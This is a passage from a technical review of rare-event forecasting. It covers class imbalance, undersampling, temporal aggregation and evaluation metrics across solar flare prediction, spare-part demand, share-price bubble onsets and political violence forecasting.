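$$p(1-p) = 0.235, \qquad p \approx 0.38 \text{ or } 0.62.$$

A base rate of 38% fits the other results better than one of 62%. Kadakol and colleagues raised an alarm when the probability of an M or X flare reached 0.35, and the probabilities were well calibrated. If 62% of the days had been events, such a low threshold should have produced alarms on more than 62% of days, but the reported TSS and HSS would then imply alarms on only about 53%. With a base rate of 38%, the same scores imply alarms on about 47% of days, a recall of roughly 69% and a false positive rate of roughly 34%.

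A base rate of 38% is nearly double the 20.6% in the official forecast record, but removing quiet days may not be the main reason. The test used data from the active period after the solar maximum of October 2024, when M flares were common and few days passed without a C flare. Removing quiet days would have a much larger effect near a solar minimum, such as in 2008, when satellites recorded fewer than 200 flares all year.

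| | SHAPE | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| TSS | 0.351 | 0.353 |
| HSS | 0.335 | 0.353 |

The network did no better than repeating the class of the previous day in the record, as Kadakol and colleagues acknowledge. Its advantage is that it gives a probability, and its Brier score of 0.197 was 16% better than the constant forecast's. Moving the threshold from 0.35 would probably not raise the TSS much, because it is already close to the base rate.

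The test is too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. The researchers give a 95% interval of 0.319 to 0.384 for the network's TSS, calculated by resampling blocks of 30 days, but the 100 test days contain only about three such blocks. Even if the days were independent, 38 events and 62 non-events would give a much wider interval, roughly 0.16 to 0.54.

A TSS of 0.35 does not show that SHAPE is worse than the official forecasts, whose TSS for M flares was 0.44 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.58 at 0.20. Those forecasts covered more than two solar cycles, including years in which a flare was very unlikely. Persistence had a TSS of 0.46 over that longer record but only 0.353 in the SHAPE test, which suggests that the SHAPE test was harder. SHAPE has a separate threshold for X flares, but its reported scores combine X and M flares, so its recall for X flares alone is unknown.

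### Balancing in newer neural networks

More recent evidence in favour of undersampling comes from Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*. Every two hours, their neural network analyses images of all the active regions on the visible side of the Sun and forecasts whether an M or X flare will occur within 24 hours. It learns how much weight to give each region from training data that don't identify which one produced the flare.

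The researchers tried undersampling, class weighting and drawing events more often during training. Undersampling to equal class sizes worked best on the validation data. Without undersampling, the network forecast "no flare" almost every time. However, the researchers kept the decision threshold at 0.5 throughout, and the network trained without undersampling might have shown more skill at a lower threshold.

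The threshold may not be the whole explanation, however. The test results imply a base rate of about 24%, close to the 20.6% for M flares in the official record. With no balancing, the official forecasts caught 53% of M-flare days at a threshold of 0.5. A well-trained network with useful information should also exceed 0.5 on some days, so imbalance may have hampered the learning itself. Comparing the AUC with and without undersampling would help settle this.

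On data from 2017 to 2024, the undersampled network had a recall of 94%, a precision of 47%, a TSS of 0.61 and an HSS of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.20, the official M-class forecasts had a TSS of 0.58 and an HSS of 0.43. The periods and test cases differ, so these scores do not establish which is better, but they do not suggest that the network is a large advance. Bauer and colleagues did not compare their network with persistence.

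ARENA was compared with Surya, a much larger network that other researchers had already trained on solar images. On data from January 2020 to April 2023, ARENA had the higher TSS (0.51 against 0.48), but Surya had the higher HSS (0.46 against 0.30). ARENA caught 87% of the events with a precision of 31%, while Surya caught 57% with a precision of 54%. The two networks differed in both training and design. Neither score determines how many false alarms are acceptable, so a user choosing between the networks would need to decide that.

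Many of ARENA's false alarms came just before or after correct ones. An alarm 25 hours before a flare, for example, counts as false because the forecast window is 24 hours. In July 2017, the forecast probability stayed high for days while one active region produced two flares, and fell when the region disappeared from view. The network may therefore be better at recognizing dangerous regions than at timing their flares.

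The choice of test cases affected the score here too. To check whether the network had identified the right region, Bauer and colleagues dropped events from 2017 if the catalogue did not name the source region. This removed about 70% of the misses but only 20% of the hits, and the TSS rose from 0.69 to 0.79. Over the same period, a version that classified each region separately had a TSS of 0.85 but a precision of only 10%, much like Model B.

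Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Operational Solar Flare Peak Flux Nowcasting*, trained a neural network to estimate the peak brightness of a flare that has already started, using the previous hour of X-ray measurements. They tried undersampling, oversampling and a weighted loss function, but none improved on training with the natural mix of C, M and X flares. The network predicts a number instead of a yes or no, so there was no decision threshold that could make balancing look useful if chosen badly.

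Yi and colleagues also report errors for X flares separately, which the balancing experiments on SWAN-SF and ARENA do not. The root mean squared error, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a factor of ten, was 0.26 for all flares and 0.87 for X flares. Three minutes after the start of a flare, the network underestimated X flares by an average factor of about 18, so an X1 flare would typically be predicted as a C6. The average error for X flares was only about 15% one minute before the peak, when a warning has little value.

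The early underestimates are partly due to the base rate. The data contain 73 C flares for each X flare, and many flares of both classes begin in similar ways. A network that minimizes squared error will forecast close to the average outcome for flares that begin this way, most of which are C flares. Giving X flares more weight would raise the estimates for them, but also for the many C flares that begin similarly. Yi and colleagues do not report X-class errors for the balanced versions, so their overall result does not show whether balancing improved the estimates for the largest flares.

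Only 226 X flares were recorded in 28 years of data. Sun and colleagues added new active regions and flares to their training data, rather than copies of existing windows, by combining observations from two satellites that together covered two solar cycles. A recurrent network trained on both cycles had a significantly higher TSS than one trained on a single cycle. Their tests left out weak flares and again grouped M and X flares together, so the size of the benefit for X flares is unknown.

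## Stock demand and financial markets: coarser time steps and thinned data

In most months nobody needs a particular aircraft part, and then a squadron may order a dozen at once. Forecasters call demand intermittent when it has many zeros and occasional orders of varying size. Such demand is common, since spare parts make up more than half of inventory according to *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022). Stocking too few parts keeps aircraft on the ground, and stocking too many ties up money. Forecasters of stock demand have often used temporal aggregation to get rid of the zeros. A recent study of share prices keeps daily time steps and thins the training data instead.

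### Adding up the months

Nikolopoulos and colleagues introduced the best-known method, the aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach (ADIDA), in 2011. Spithourakis, Petropoulos and colleagues break it into four steps in *A systemic view of the ADIDA framework*. First, the forecaster collects demand at the finest time step available. Second, the forecaster sums demand over blocks of equal length, working backwards from the latest month and discarding any months left over at the start. Third, the forecaster extrapolates the block totals with an ordinary forecasting method. Finally, the forecaster divides the forecast total among the months of the coming block.

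Suppose a storekeeper has one year of demand for a part.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly demand | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 0 |
| Quarterly total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

Eight of the twelve months are zero, but none of the quarters is. The simplest forecast, called the naïve forecast, repeats the latest value. With monthly data, it gives zero for every coming month because December was zero. With quarterly data, it gives 12 parts for the next quarter, which the storekeeper can spread evenly over the three months or divide in the same pattern as the previous quarter. If the next order is for 12 parts and comes in March, the forecasts compare as follows.

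| Forecast | Jan | Feb | Mar | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly naïve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 144 |
| Quarterly, spread evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 96 |
| Quarterly, previous pattern | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 288 |
| Actual demand | 0 | 0 | 12 | | |

Both quarterly forecasts get the total exactly right. The even spread contains no spike, so its recall for large events is zero at a threshold of ten parts a month. Copying the previous pattern puts the spike in the wrong month. The forecast of zero has the lowest absolute error, but it would leave the shelf empty in March.

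Whether the lost date matters depends on how the storekeeper orders. If a delivery takes two months and the storekeeper checks the stock once a month, each order has to cover about three months of demand, so it matters little which month contains the spike. Nikolopoulos and colleagues therefore tried setting the block length to the delivery time plus the interval between checks. Spithourakis and colleagues describe the results as remarkably good.

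The 2011 study used demand for 5,000 spare parts of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) from January 1996 to December 2002. Forecasters still test new methods on these records, as in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026) and *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026). Nikolopoulos and colleagues grouped demand into blocks of 2 to 24 months and applied two methods, the naïve forecast and the Syntetos–Boylan approximation, which estimates the size of orders and the interval between them separately. Aggregation improved accuracy, and the naïve forecast beat the Syntetos–Boylan approximation. Spreading each block's total evenly over its months worked best.

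The improvement was in average error over all months, which does not show how well the forecasts predicted large orders. Babai, Boylan and Rostami-Tabar (2022), in *Demand Forecasting in Supply Chains*, review later work that comes closer to measuring this, including a 2012 study that simulated stock control for 4,815 of the RAF parts. It found that aggregation gave better service for the money when the target was a high chance of not running out. Meeting such a target requires enough stock for unusually large demands, so this is indirect evidence that aggregation helps with them.

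Another study in the review, from 2017, added up demand over blocks as long as the delivery time and fitted a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to the highest totals. On 5,549 car and aircraft parts, this method came closer to the target service level than using the recorded totals alone. The fitted distribution can give a probability to totals larger than any on record, which SMOTE's interpolation cannot do. A storekeeper can use it to estimate how much stock a quarter of unusually high demand might require, but not to predict when such a quarter will come.

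Long blocks also leave few totals to learn from. Eighty-four months contain only three complete blocks of 24 months, and the forecaster has to discard the oldest year. If blocks overlap, each starting one month after the last, the same record contains 73 blocks of 12 months instead of seven. But one large order then appears in up to 12 consecutive blocks, so most of the additional large totals come from counting the same order again, as with the overlapping heatwave fortnights.

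### Forecasting at several resolutions at once

Instead of choosing one block length, a forecaster can use several and combine the results. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, sets out a 2014 method of this kind. It fits an exponential smoothing model, a weighted average in which recent values count most, to the series at each block length. If the model for blocks of $k$ months estimates a current level $L_k$ and a trend $T_k$, and there are $K$ block lengths, the monthly forecast is

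$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L_k+T_k}{k}.$$

Dividing by $k$ converts each block total to a monthly figure. In 2015 Petropoulos and Kourentzes adapted the idea to intermittent demand and found that combining block lengths was more accurate than using a single one. In the spare-part example, naïve forecasts from blocks of one, three and twelve months give 0, 4 and 1.5 parts a month, which average 1.8. The storekeeper no longer has to choose a block length, but the forecast is still the same for every month.

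Temporal hierarchies make forecasts at different time resolutions agree. Suppose separate models forecast 3 and 4 parts for the next two quarters but 10 for the half-year. If all three forecasts have independent errors of similar size, the smallest least-squares adjustment changes each by one part, to 4, 5 and 9. When one forecast is known to be more reliable, the method changes it less. The reconciled quarterly forecasts include information from the half-yearly model, but a half-yearly forecast doesn't indicate which quarter will have a spike.

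### When aggregation hurts

Aggregation averages out noise. If monthly fluctuations are independent, the average of $A$ months has a standard deviation $\sqrt{A}$ times smaller than that of a single month. Spithourakis and colleagues show that the same averaging delays the response to a real change and flattens peaks. It can also reverse a seasonal pattern. If demand is high for six months and low for the next six, a naïve forecast from six-month blocks predicts high demand for the low season and low demand for the high one. The researchers recommend removing the seasonal pattern before aggregating and restoring it afterwards.

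Whether aggregation improves a forecast depends largely on autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos (2021), in *To aggregate or not to aggregate*, derived the mean squared error of exponential smoothing forecasts, with and without aggregation, for the total over several coming months. Aggregation cut the error by up to 34% where high months tended to follow low ones, and by up to 13% where the months were unrelated. It increased the error where high months tended to follow high ones, because the latest months are then the best guide to the next and aggregation mixes them with older ones.

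They checked the last result on 5,092 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, nearly all with strong positive autocorrelation. Aggregation made the forecasts worse at every block length and every length of record. This does not contradict the RAF study, because the M4 series were long business and financial series without intermittent demand. But it suggests caution about aggregating when rare events cluster, as flares do.

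A forecaster who needs a total can also forecast each month from the original data and add up the forecasts. Rostami-Tabar and Mircetic (2023), in *Exploring the association between time series features and forecasting by temporal aggregation*, found this significantly more accurate on the monthly M4 series than aggregating the data first, especially over longer horizons. Adding up the forecasts tended to work better for series with strong trends and autocorrelation, while irregular or strongly seasonal series were more likely to benefit from aggregating first.

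### One series at six resolutions

Moreira's own experiment, from July 2026, compared ten models at six resolutions on a single series, the value of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024. Each model forecast a year ahead at every resolution, from one annual step to 365 daily steps. The main measure was the error in the year's total, as a percentage of the true total, averaged over eight test periods. The table shows six of the ten models. ARIMAX and Holt-Winters are statistical models that use past values, while the LSTM and N-BEATS are neural networks.

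| Model | Annual | Quarterly | Monthly | Two-weekly | Weekly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 17.0% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| ARIMAX | 13.6% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 29.9% | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| Holt-Winters | 37.8% | 20.8% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 65.5% | 425.9% |
| XGBoost | 26.9% | 29.0% | 21.0% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 17.2% |
| LSTM | 41.5% | 27.1% | 19.7% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 4.4% |
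| N-BEATS | – | 19.8% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 10.8% |

Moreira calls it a paradox that finer time steps provide more training data but worse forecasts, and attributes the worse forecasts to errors that compound when a model uses each forecast as input for the next. However, only four of the ten models became clearly worse when the data went from monthly to daily, while five improved and linear regression barely changed. The best result in the experiment came from an LSTM on daily data, but Moreira trained it from only one random starting point and warns against taking the exact figure as definitive.

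The explanation is also too general. In Moreira's simplest example, each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, plus noise. If the true multiple is 0.99 and the model estimates 0.995, the resulting error grows to a quarter of the starting value after about 138 steps and then shrinks, because the forecasts from both multiples decay towards zero. Errors grow exponentially in this example only if the multiple exceeds 1.

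The experiment measured average errors per time step and the error in the annual total, but not how well models detected large spikes. A model could get the total right while missing every unusually large contract.

### Which days will have any activity?

*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, September 2026) instead tests how well 12 time-series foundation models predict timing. These are neural networks that have learned from large collections of time series and can forecast new ones without further training. The five datasets consist largely of zeros and cover individual customers' Amazon purchases, sales in two sets of shops, New York taxi pickups and views of Wikipedia pages. For each window of 64 future days or hours, the researchers ranked the time steps by forecast value and checked whether those with some activity came first.

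They measured the PR-AUC within each window and rescaled it so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For comparison, they used a simple baseline that needs no training, such as the average activity on each day of the week. They also trained linear classifiers to predict activity from the internal features of six of the foundation models.

| Data | Share of zeros | Score of the reference | Largest gain from a model's forecast | Largest gain from a trained classifier |
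|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases | 87.5% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Favorita shop sales | 45.7% | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| M5 shop sales | 64.1% | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| New York taxis | 73.7% | 0.185 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Wikipedia views | 65.6% | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.057 |

The models' own forecasts added little. Seven of the 12 models report the median of their forecast distribution, which is zero whenever the chance of activity is below 50%, so it can't distinguish a day with a 1% chance from one with 49%. The fixed decision threshold of 0.5 hid the skill of untreated clinical models in much the same way. Averaging the forecast quantiles instead of taking the median raised the largest gain from 0.031 to 0.057. But the five models that don't report medians gained equally little, so the use of medians doesn't fully explain the small gains. The trained classifiers beat their own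 model's forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons.

Schoess and von Wangenheim left out Croston's method, a classic technique for intermittent demand, because its forecast is the same for every future step. A flat forecast cannot rank the steps, so it scores zero. ADIDA would also score zero if it used a naïve forecast and spread the total evenly. Used this way, it gives no information about dates, though that is no reason to avoid it for setting stock levels.

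This study did not measure large spikes either, because it counted any positive value as an event, whether one sale or a hundred. Ranking days by the chance of any activity can even make spikes harder to catch. Suppose one day has a 50% chance of an order for one part, and another has a 10% chance of an order for 20. This ranking puts the first day higher, but a storekeeper worried about running out should watch the second, which has an expected demand of two parts instead of half a part.

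### Forecasting when a share price will take off

Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, forecasts the start of episodes in which a share price accelerates. A statistical test by Phillips, Shi and Yu defines the episodes. Its starting point is that an ordinary price (on a logarithmic scale) follows a random walk, so past movements don't help to predict the next one. The alternative is

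$$p_t = (1+\delta)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \delta > 0,$$

in which deviations feed on themselves. For each day, the test examines every sufficiently long stretch of prices ending that day and flags the day if the strongest sign of acceleration exceeds what 95% of simulated random walks produce. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas publishes indicators based on tests of this family for house prices.

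Singh joined flagged runs separated by no more than two days and kept those lasting at least five days as episodes. The event is the onset, the first day of an episode. For each stock not already in an episode, the model forecasts whether an onset will occur within the next 5, 10 or 20 trading days. The data cover 350 American stocks from 2004 to 2011 and contain 705,061 stock-days (one stock on one day) but only 1,285 episodes.

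Depending on the forecast window, one onset can cause up to 5, 10 or 20 stock-days to count as events. The average base rate in the test periods therefore rises from 0.37% to 0.71% and 1.43% as the window lengthens, while the number of onsets stays about the same. In the quietest of the five test periods, only 13 stock-days were events at the 5-day horizon, and these may come from as few as three onsets.

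Neighbouring stock-days also share most of their price history, as the solar windows share their magnetic measurements. To prevent leakage, Singh left 140 trading days between the training and test data. The gap had to exceed 87 days because the predictors look back up to 60 days, and it can take 27 days after a forecast to establish whether an onset within the 20-day window began a lasting episode.

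### Choosing which stock-days to keep

Singh compared training on all the data with four ways to thin it, keeping between 1% and 20% of the stock-days. The first draws stock-days at random from the whole set, and the second draws the same fraction from the events as from the non-events. The third, balanced sampling, aims for equal numbers of each and keeps every event if there are too few. The fourth groups similar stock-days of the same class and keeps the one nearest the centre of each group.

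Suppose the training data contain 400,000 stock-days, 2,840 of which are events, and the analyst wants to keep 2.5%, or 10,000. Random sampling would keep about 71 events. Balanced sampling would keep all 2,840, along with 5,000 non-events. Each non-event would then stand for about 79 of the originals, and Singh gives it that weight so that thinning does not change the weighted class mix. The model, a set of boosted trees, also uses class weighting in every version, so that events and non-events have equal total weight.

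The class weighting is the reason for drawing equal numbers of events and non-events. It makes each event count for so much that a small random sample of events gives a very noisy estimate of the total training penalty. Singh proves that, for a fixed number of stock-days, an even split minimises this noise if the unweighted penalties vary equally within each class. At a base rate of 0.71%, drawing the same fraction from both classes would produce about 35 times the variance of an even split. Wang's warning against cutting non-events down to equal numbers still holds, because it concerns an analyst who already has every event and could easily keep more non-events.

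The table gives the PR-AUC, averaged over five test periods of six months each, with 2.5% of the data kept.

| Training data | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stock-days | 0.0213 | 0.0217 | 0.0328 |
| Random sample | 0.0145 | 0.0203 | 0.0279 |
| Same fraction of each class | 0.0167 | 0.0180 | 0.0292 |
| Nearest to group centres | 0.0143 | 0.0220 | 0.0289 |
| Balanced sample | 0.0224 | 0.0299 | 0.0392 |
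| Score of a constant forecast | 0.0037 | 0.0071 | 0.0143 |

At the 5-day horizon, balanced sampling made no clear difference at any of the five fractions Singh kept. At 10 days, it beat the full data at every fraction, by 0.0052 to 0.0086, and made the whole procedure 2.4 to 3.1 times faster. At 20 days, it was also ahead at every fraction, but the 95% intervals for the gains all included zero.

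The theory describes how closely a sample reproduces the training objective for the full data, so it cannot explain why a sample would beat the full data. Singh suggests that removing near-identical quiet days may limit overfitting, or that the model's settings, which were the same throughout, may suit a smaller dataset. The theory also predicted the largest advantage over the other sampling methods at the 5-day horizon, where events are rarest, but Singh acknowledges that this did not happen.

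More than half of the 10-day gain at 2.5% comes from one test period, July to December 2010. In that period, the model trained on all the data had an AUC of 0.14, so it ranked the stocks almost backwards, while the balanced version performed about as well as usual. Without that period, the average gain falls from 0.0082 to 0.0045. The balanced version was ahead in all five periods, but if the two versions were equally good, one of them would still lead in all five with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 6%. Singh also tested 54 combinations of method, fraction and horizon, and does not treat any of the gains as confirmed.

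### A fixed budget of false alarms

Singh also tested the models with the number of false alerts a user will accept set at 0.5, 1 or 2 per stock per year. For each limit, Singh chose the decision threshold that met it on earlier data, then left that threshold unchanged for the test. Alerts for the same stock within five days counted as one. An alert was false if no onset followed within the forecast window, and an episode counted as detected if at least one alert came within the window before its onset.

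| Horizon | Training data | Episodes detected at budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 | Actual false alerts per stock per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Balanced 2.5% | 10.1%, 17.5%, 31.5% | 0.57, 0.94, 1.47 |
| 5 days | All | 9.9%, 20.5%, 35.2% | 0.80, 1.32, 1.90 |
| 10 days | Balanced 2.5% | 11.5%, 24.1%, 42.5% | 0.61, 1.03, 1.64 |
| 10 days | All | 15.3%, 25.1%, 40.5% | 1.16, 1.51, 1.84 |
| 20 days | Balanced 2.5% | 24.9%, 34.9%, 45.4% | 0.91, 1.34, 2.01 |
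| 20 days | All | 28.3%, 34.0%, 46.1% | 1.20, 1.57, 2.48 |

At the same nominal budget, the two versions detected similar shares of episodes, but the one trained on all the data raised more false alerts, so it is fairer to compare them at the same actual number of false alerts. At the 10-day horizon, the balanced version detected 42.5% of episodes with 1.64 false alerts per stock per year. Interpolating between the results of the version trained on all the data gives about 31% at that rate. The balanced version also did better at the other two horizons, but by less. Singh gives no margin of error for these differences, and the failure in late 2010 probably accounts for some of the gap at 10 and 20 days.

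The thresholds often missed their budgets because conditions changed between the earlier data and the test. With a budget of 0.5 false alerts, the 10-day model trained on all the data raised 1.16. A user with a strict limit would need to leave a margin or adjust the threshold as false alerts accumulate.

For the balanced 10-day model at the largest budget, the median warning came 6.5 trading days before the onset. At 1.64 false alerts per stock per year, someone following all 350 stocks would receive more than two false alerts per trading day on average. The test data contain 779 event days at the 5-day horizon, which suggests about 156 onsets in 860 stock-years if each onset contributed five event days. By that estimate, roughly one alert in twenty would be correct. That may be acceptable to an analyst choosing which stocks to examine, but Singh did not test whether anyone could trade profitably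 on the alerts.

### Counting episodes or counting days

Recall by episode can differ greatly from recall by day. Suppose two episodes each have ten eligible days in the window before onset, so that 20 stock-days count as events. One alert in each window detects both episodes but covers only two of the 20 stock-days, so episode recall is 100% and daily recall is 10%. If there is an alert on each of the ten days before one onset and none before the other, both episode recall and daily recall are 50%.

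An episode counts as detected if the model raises an alert on any of the ten days before onset. If the model raised alerts independently on a fraction $r$ of those days, it would detect a fraction $1-(1-r)^{10}$ of the episodes. A daily recall of just 5.4% would then be enough to produce the 42.5% in the table. If the model instead always raised alerts on either all ten days or none, the two recalls would be equal. Consecutive days have similar predictors, so the actual daily recall is probably between 5.4% and 42.5%.

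Episode recall is closer to what a user needs, since one timely warning may be enough, and it avoids counting a single onset ten times. But it also rises when the forecast window gets longer, because an alert can count on more days. The higher recall at 20 days therefore does not mean the model is better at that horizon.

Episodes also differ in size, and Singh's recall gives a five-day acceleration the same weight as one that lasts for months. The only check on size raised the minimum duration from five days to ten. This left fewer episodes, but the pattern of results was similar where enough remained. The price archive may also leave out companies that collapsed and were delisted, so some of the most extreme cases may be missing.

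## Political violence: forecasting by month or by year

Researchers who forecast wars and coups must also choose a forecast window. Many older models gave one forecast per country per year, while the main warning systems now forecast by month or by four-week period. A longer window is more likely to contain an event, so scores tend to rise with its length. This can make it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects better forecasts or an easier question.

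How rare political violence is depends on the unit of analysis. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) counts deaths in armed conflicts that involve a government, and 87% of country-months (one country in one month) have none. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data for Africa and the Middle East, divided into 13,110 grid cells about 55 km across. Irregular leadership changes, such as coups, are rarer still, according to figures in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014).

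| Event | Unit | Base rate | Non-events per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict deaths | Country-month | 13% | 7 |
| Conflict deaths | Grid cell-month | under 0.4% | about 250 or more |
| Irregular leadership change | Country-month | 0.17% | 584 |

### Collecting fewer peaceful cases

Research on wars between states often uses dyads, or pairs of countries. With 190 countries there are 17,955 pairs, nearly all of them at peace. *ReLogit*, a paper on software for rare events, mentions conflict data with more than a quarter of a million dyads, only a few of which were at war.

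King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, argued that building such data sets wastes effort. Scholars feared having too few wars, so they gathered huge numbers of cases but measured few explanatory variables, and those poorly. King and Zeng recommended collecting data on every war and only a tiny fraction of the peaceful dyads, which can cut the variable costs of data collection by as much as 99%. They made the same case to political scientists in a companion article, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (2001). Undersampling saved computing time in the wildfire and heatwave studies, where the data already existed, but here it saves research time that scholars can use to measure better predictors.

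The sample then contains far too many wars, which raises the intercept of a logistic regression. If $\tau$ is the true base rate, $\bar y$ is the share of wars in the sample and $\hat\beta_0$ is the estimated intercept, the corrected intercept is

$$\beta_0 = \hat\beta_0 - \ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right].$$

This is the undersampling formula from the clinical studies, written for log-odds. The other coefficients need no correction if the peaceful dyads are a random sample and the logistic equation is right.

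Suppose 500 of 250,000 dyads are at war, and a scholar studies all 500 along with 2,500 peaceful ones, or 1.2% of the full data. The term in brackets is 499 × 0.2, or 99.8, so the intercept falls by the logarithm of 99.8, which is 4.6. A dyad with a 50% chance of war before this correction has a chance of about 1% after it. By Wang's formula, keeping five peaceful dyads per war raises the standard errors by about 10% in the simplest case.

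King and Zeng also warned that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* gives their formula for the bias of the intercept in a model with one predictor. If the data contain $n_1$ events, which make up a share $\pi$ of all cases, the bias is about

$$-\frac{1-2\pi}{2n_1(1-\pi)}.$$

When events are rare, the bias in the estimated log-odds is close to $-1/(2n_1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of events. With ten wars, the estimated odds would be about 5% too low, and with a hundred wars about 0.5%, however many peaceful dyads there are. The bias is small in this simple case but can be larger in models with many predictors.

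### From months to years

Merging months into years is another way to reduce the number of peaceful cases. If the chance of an event in any one month is $p$, the chance of a quiet month is $1-p$. If the months are independent, the chance of $k$ quiet months in a row is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one event is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a monthly base rate of 0.5%, merging months into years raises the base rate to $1 - 0.995^{12}$, or 5.8%, and lowers the imbalance ratio from 199:1 to 16:1, but it adds no events. Over ten years, 200 countries have 24,000 country-months, 120 of them with an event, or 2,000 country-years, about 117 of them with an event. Merging removes 92% of the non-events. It also loses a few events, because some country-years contain more than one.

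Violence usually clusters, which makes the gain smaller. Let $q$ be the chance that one violent month follows another. To keep the monthly base rate at $p$, violence must break out after a peaceful month with probability

$$a = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-p}.$$

A year is peaceful if its first month is peaceful and violence does not break out in any of the next eleven, so the yearly base rate is $1-(1-p)(1-a)^{11}$. The table applies this formula to the same 120 violent months.

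| Chance that a violent month follows another | Yearly base rate | Imbalance ratio | Violent years out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent months) | 5.8% | 16:1 | 117 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 30:1 | 64 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 62:1 | 32 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 94:1 | 21 |

If every violent year had violence in all twelve months, the 120 violent months would make up ten violent years, and the yearly base rate would be 0.5%, the same as the monthly rate.

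The formula for independent months gives nearly the right yearly base rate for leadership changes, because a country seldom loses two leaders in one year. For civil wars, where deaths occur in 13% of country-months, the formula gives 81%, but the true rate is far lower because the same countries stay at war month after month.

### Leadership changes in 2014

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force sponsored the forecasts of irregular leadership changes by Beger and colleagues. A change is irregular if the leader is removed in breach of the state's laws and conventions. Military coups made up 35% of the 45 cases between March 2001 and March 2014, and mass protests another 38%. Each case counts equally, whether it is the resignation of Romania's prime minister during protests in 2012 or a rebel victory in a civil war.

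The researchers used monthly data on up to 168 countries. Their models estimate whether a country is at risk at all, mostly from slow-moving conditions such as wealth. They separately estimate when a change is likely, from signs such as protests or threats between the government and its opponents. The researchers combined seven such models, on themes including unrest in neighbouring countries and financial trouble. One was loosely based on a 2010 model by Goldstone and colleagues, who compared outbreaks of instability with a random selection of stable cases, much as King and Zeng recommend.

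The combined model's monthly forecasts for the whole period look poor at both decision thresholds, even though the period includes the training data.

| Decision threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Precision counting near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 22 | 22 | 2,199 | 50% | 0.99% | 4.37% |
| 1.6% | 4 | 40 | 77 | 9.1% | 4.9% | 52% |

The last column also counts an alarm as correct if it came within six months of a leadership change. At the higher threshold, 38 of the 77 false alarms qualify, so precision rises from 4 in 81 to 42 in 81. The model therefore often identified the right country but missed the month of the leadership change.

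However, the forecasts are the same and the target is much larger. Only 0.17% of randomly placed alarms would fall in the exact month of a change, but up to 2.2% would fall within six months of one. At the higher threshold, the alarms were 29 times as precise as random ones when only the exact month counted and at least 23 times as precise when near misses counted too. At the lower threshold, the ratio fell from about six to about two. It is unclear from the description of the method whether alarms raised after a change count as near misses. If only earlier alarms do, the chance rate is about 1.2%, and the alarms are 43 times as precise as random ones at the higher threshold and nearly four times as precise at the lower one.

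Users would want to know the recall by episode, which is how many of the 44 changes had at least one alarm in the preceding six months. The near-miss count doesn't show this, because many of the 38 alarms may have preceded the same few changes.

### A better forecast or an easier question

Beger and colleagues also converted their monthly probabilities into yearly ones. Since the probabilities differ from month to month, they used

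$$P_{\text{year}} = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{12}(1-p_m),$$

and counted a country-year as an event if any of its months was one. They did this partly to allow a fair comparison with earlier task force models, which worked by year. The table compares the two sets of forecasts for the test period, May 2012 to March 2014. The yearly base rate and false positive rate follow from the reported accuracy, which implies about 490 country-years.

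| | By month | By year |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.21% | about 1.6% |
| Recall | 25% (2 of 8) | 50% (4 of 8) |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | about 1.0% |
| Precision | 7.4% (2 of 27) | 44.4% (4 of 9) |
| AUC | 0.839 | 0.959 |

Precision is six times as high by year, but most of the increase comes from the higher base rate. With the monthly recall and false positive rate unchanged, a base rate of 1.6% would raise precision to 38% without any improvement in skill. The rest of the increase, from 38% to 44%, comes from two more hits, partly offset by a higher false positive rate.

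The higher recall and AUC don't show that coarser data produce better forecasts either, because both columns come from the same monthly model. A forecaster who can tell which countries are unstable, but not when their leaders will fall, will do better when only the year has to be right. To test whether aggregation improves skill, researchers would have to train one model on monthly data and another on yearly data, then evaluate both on the same yearly question.

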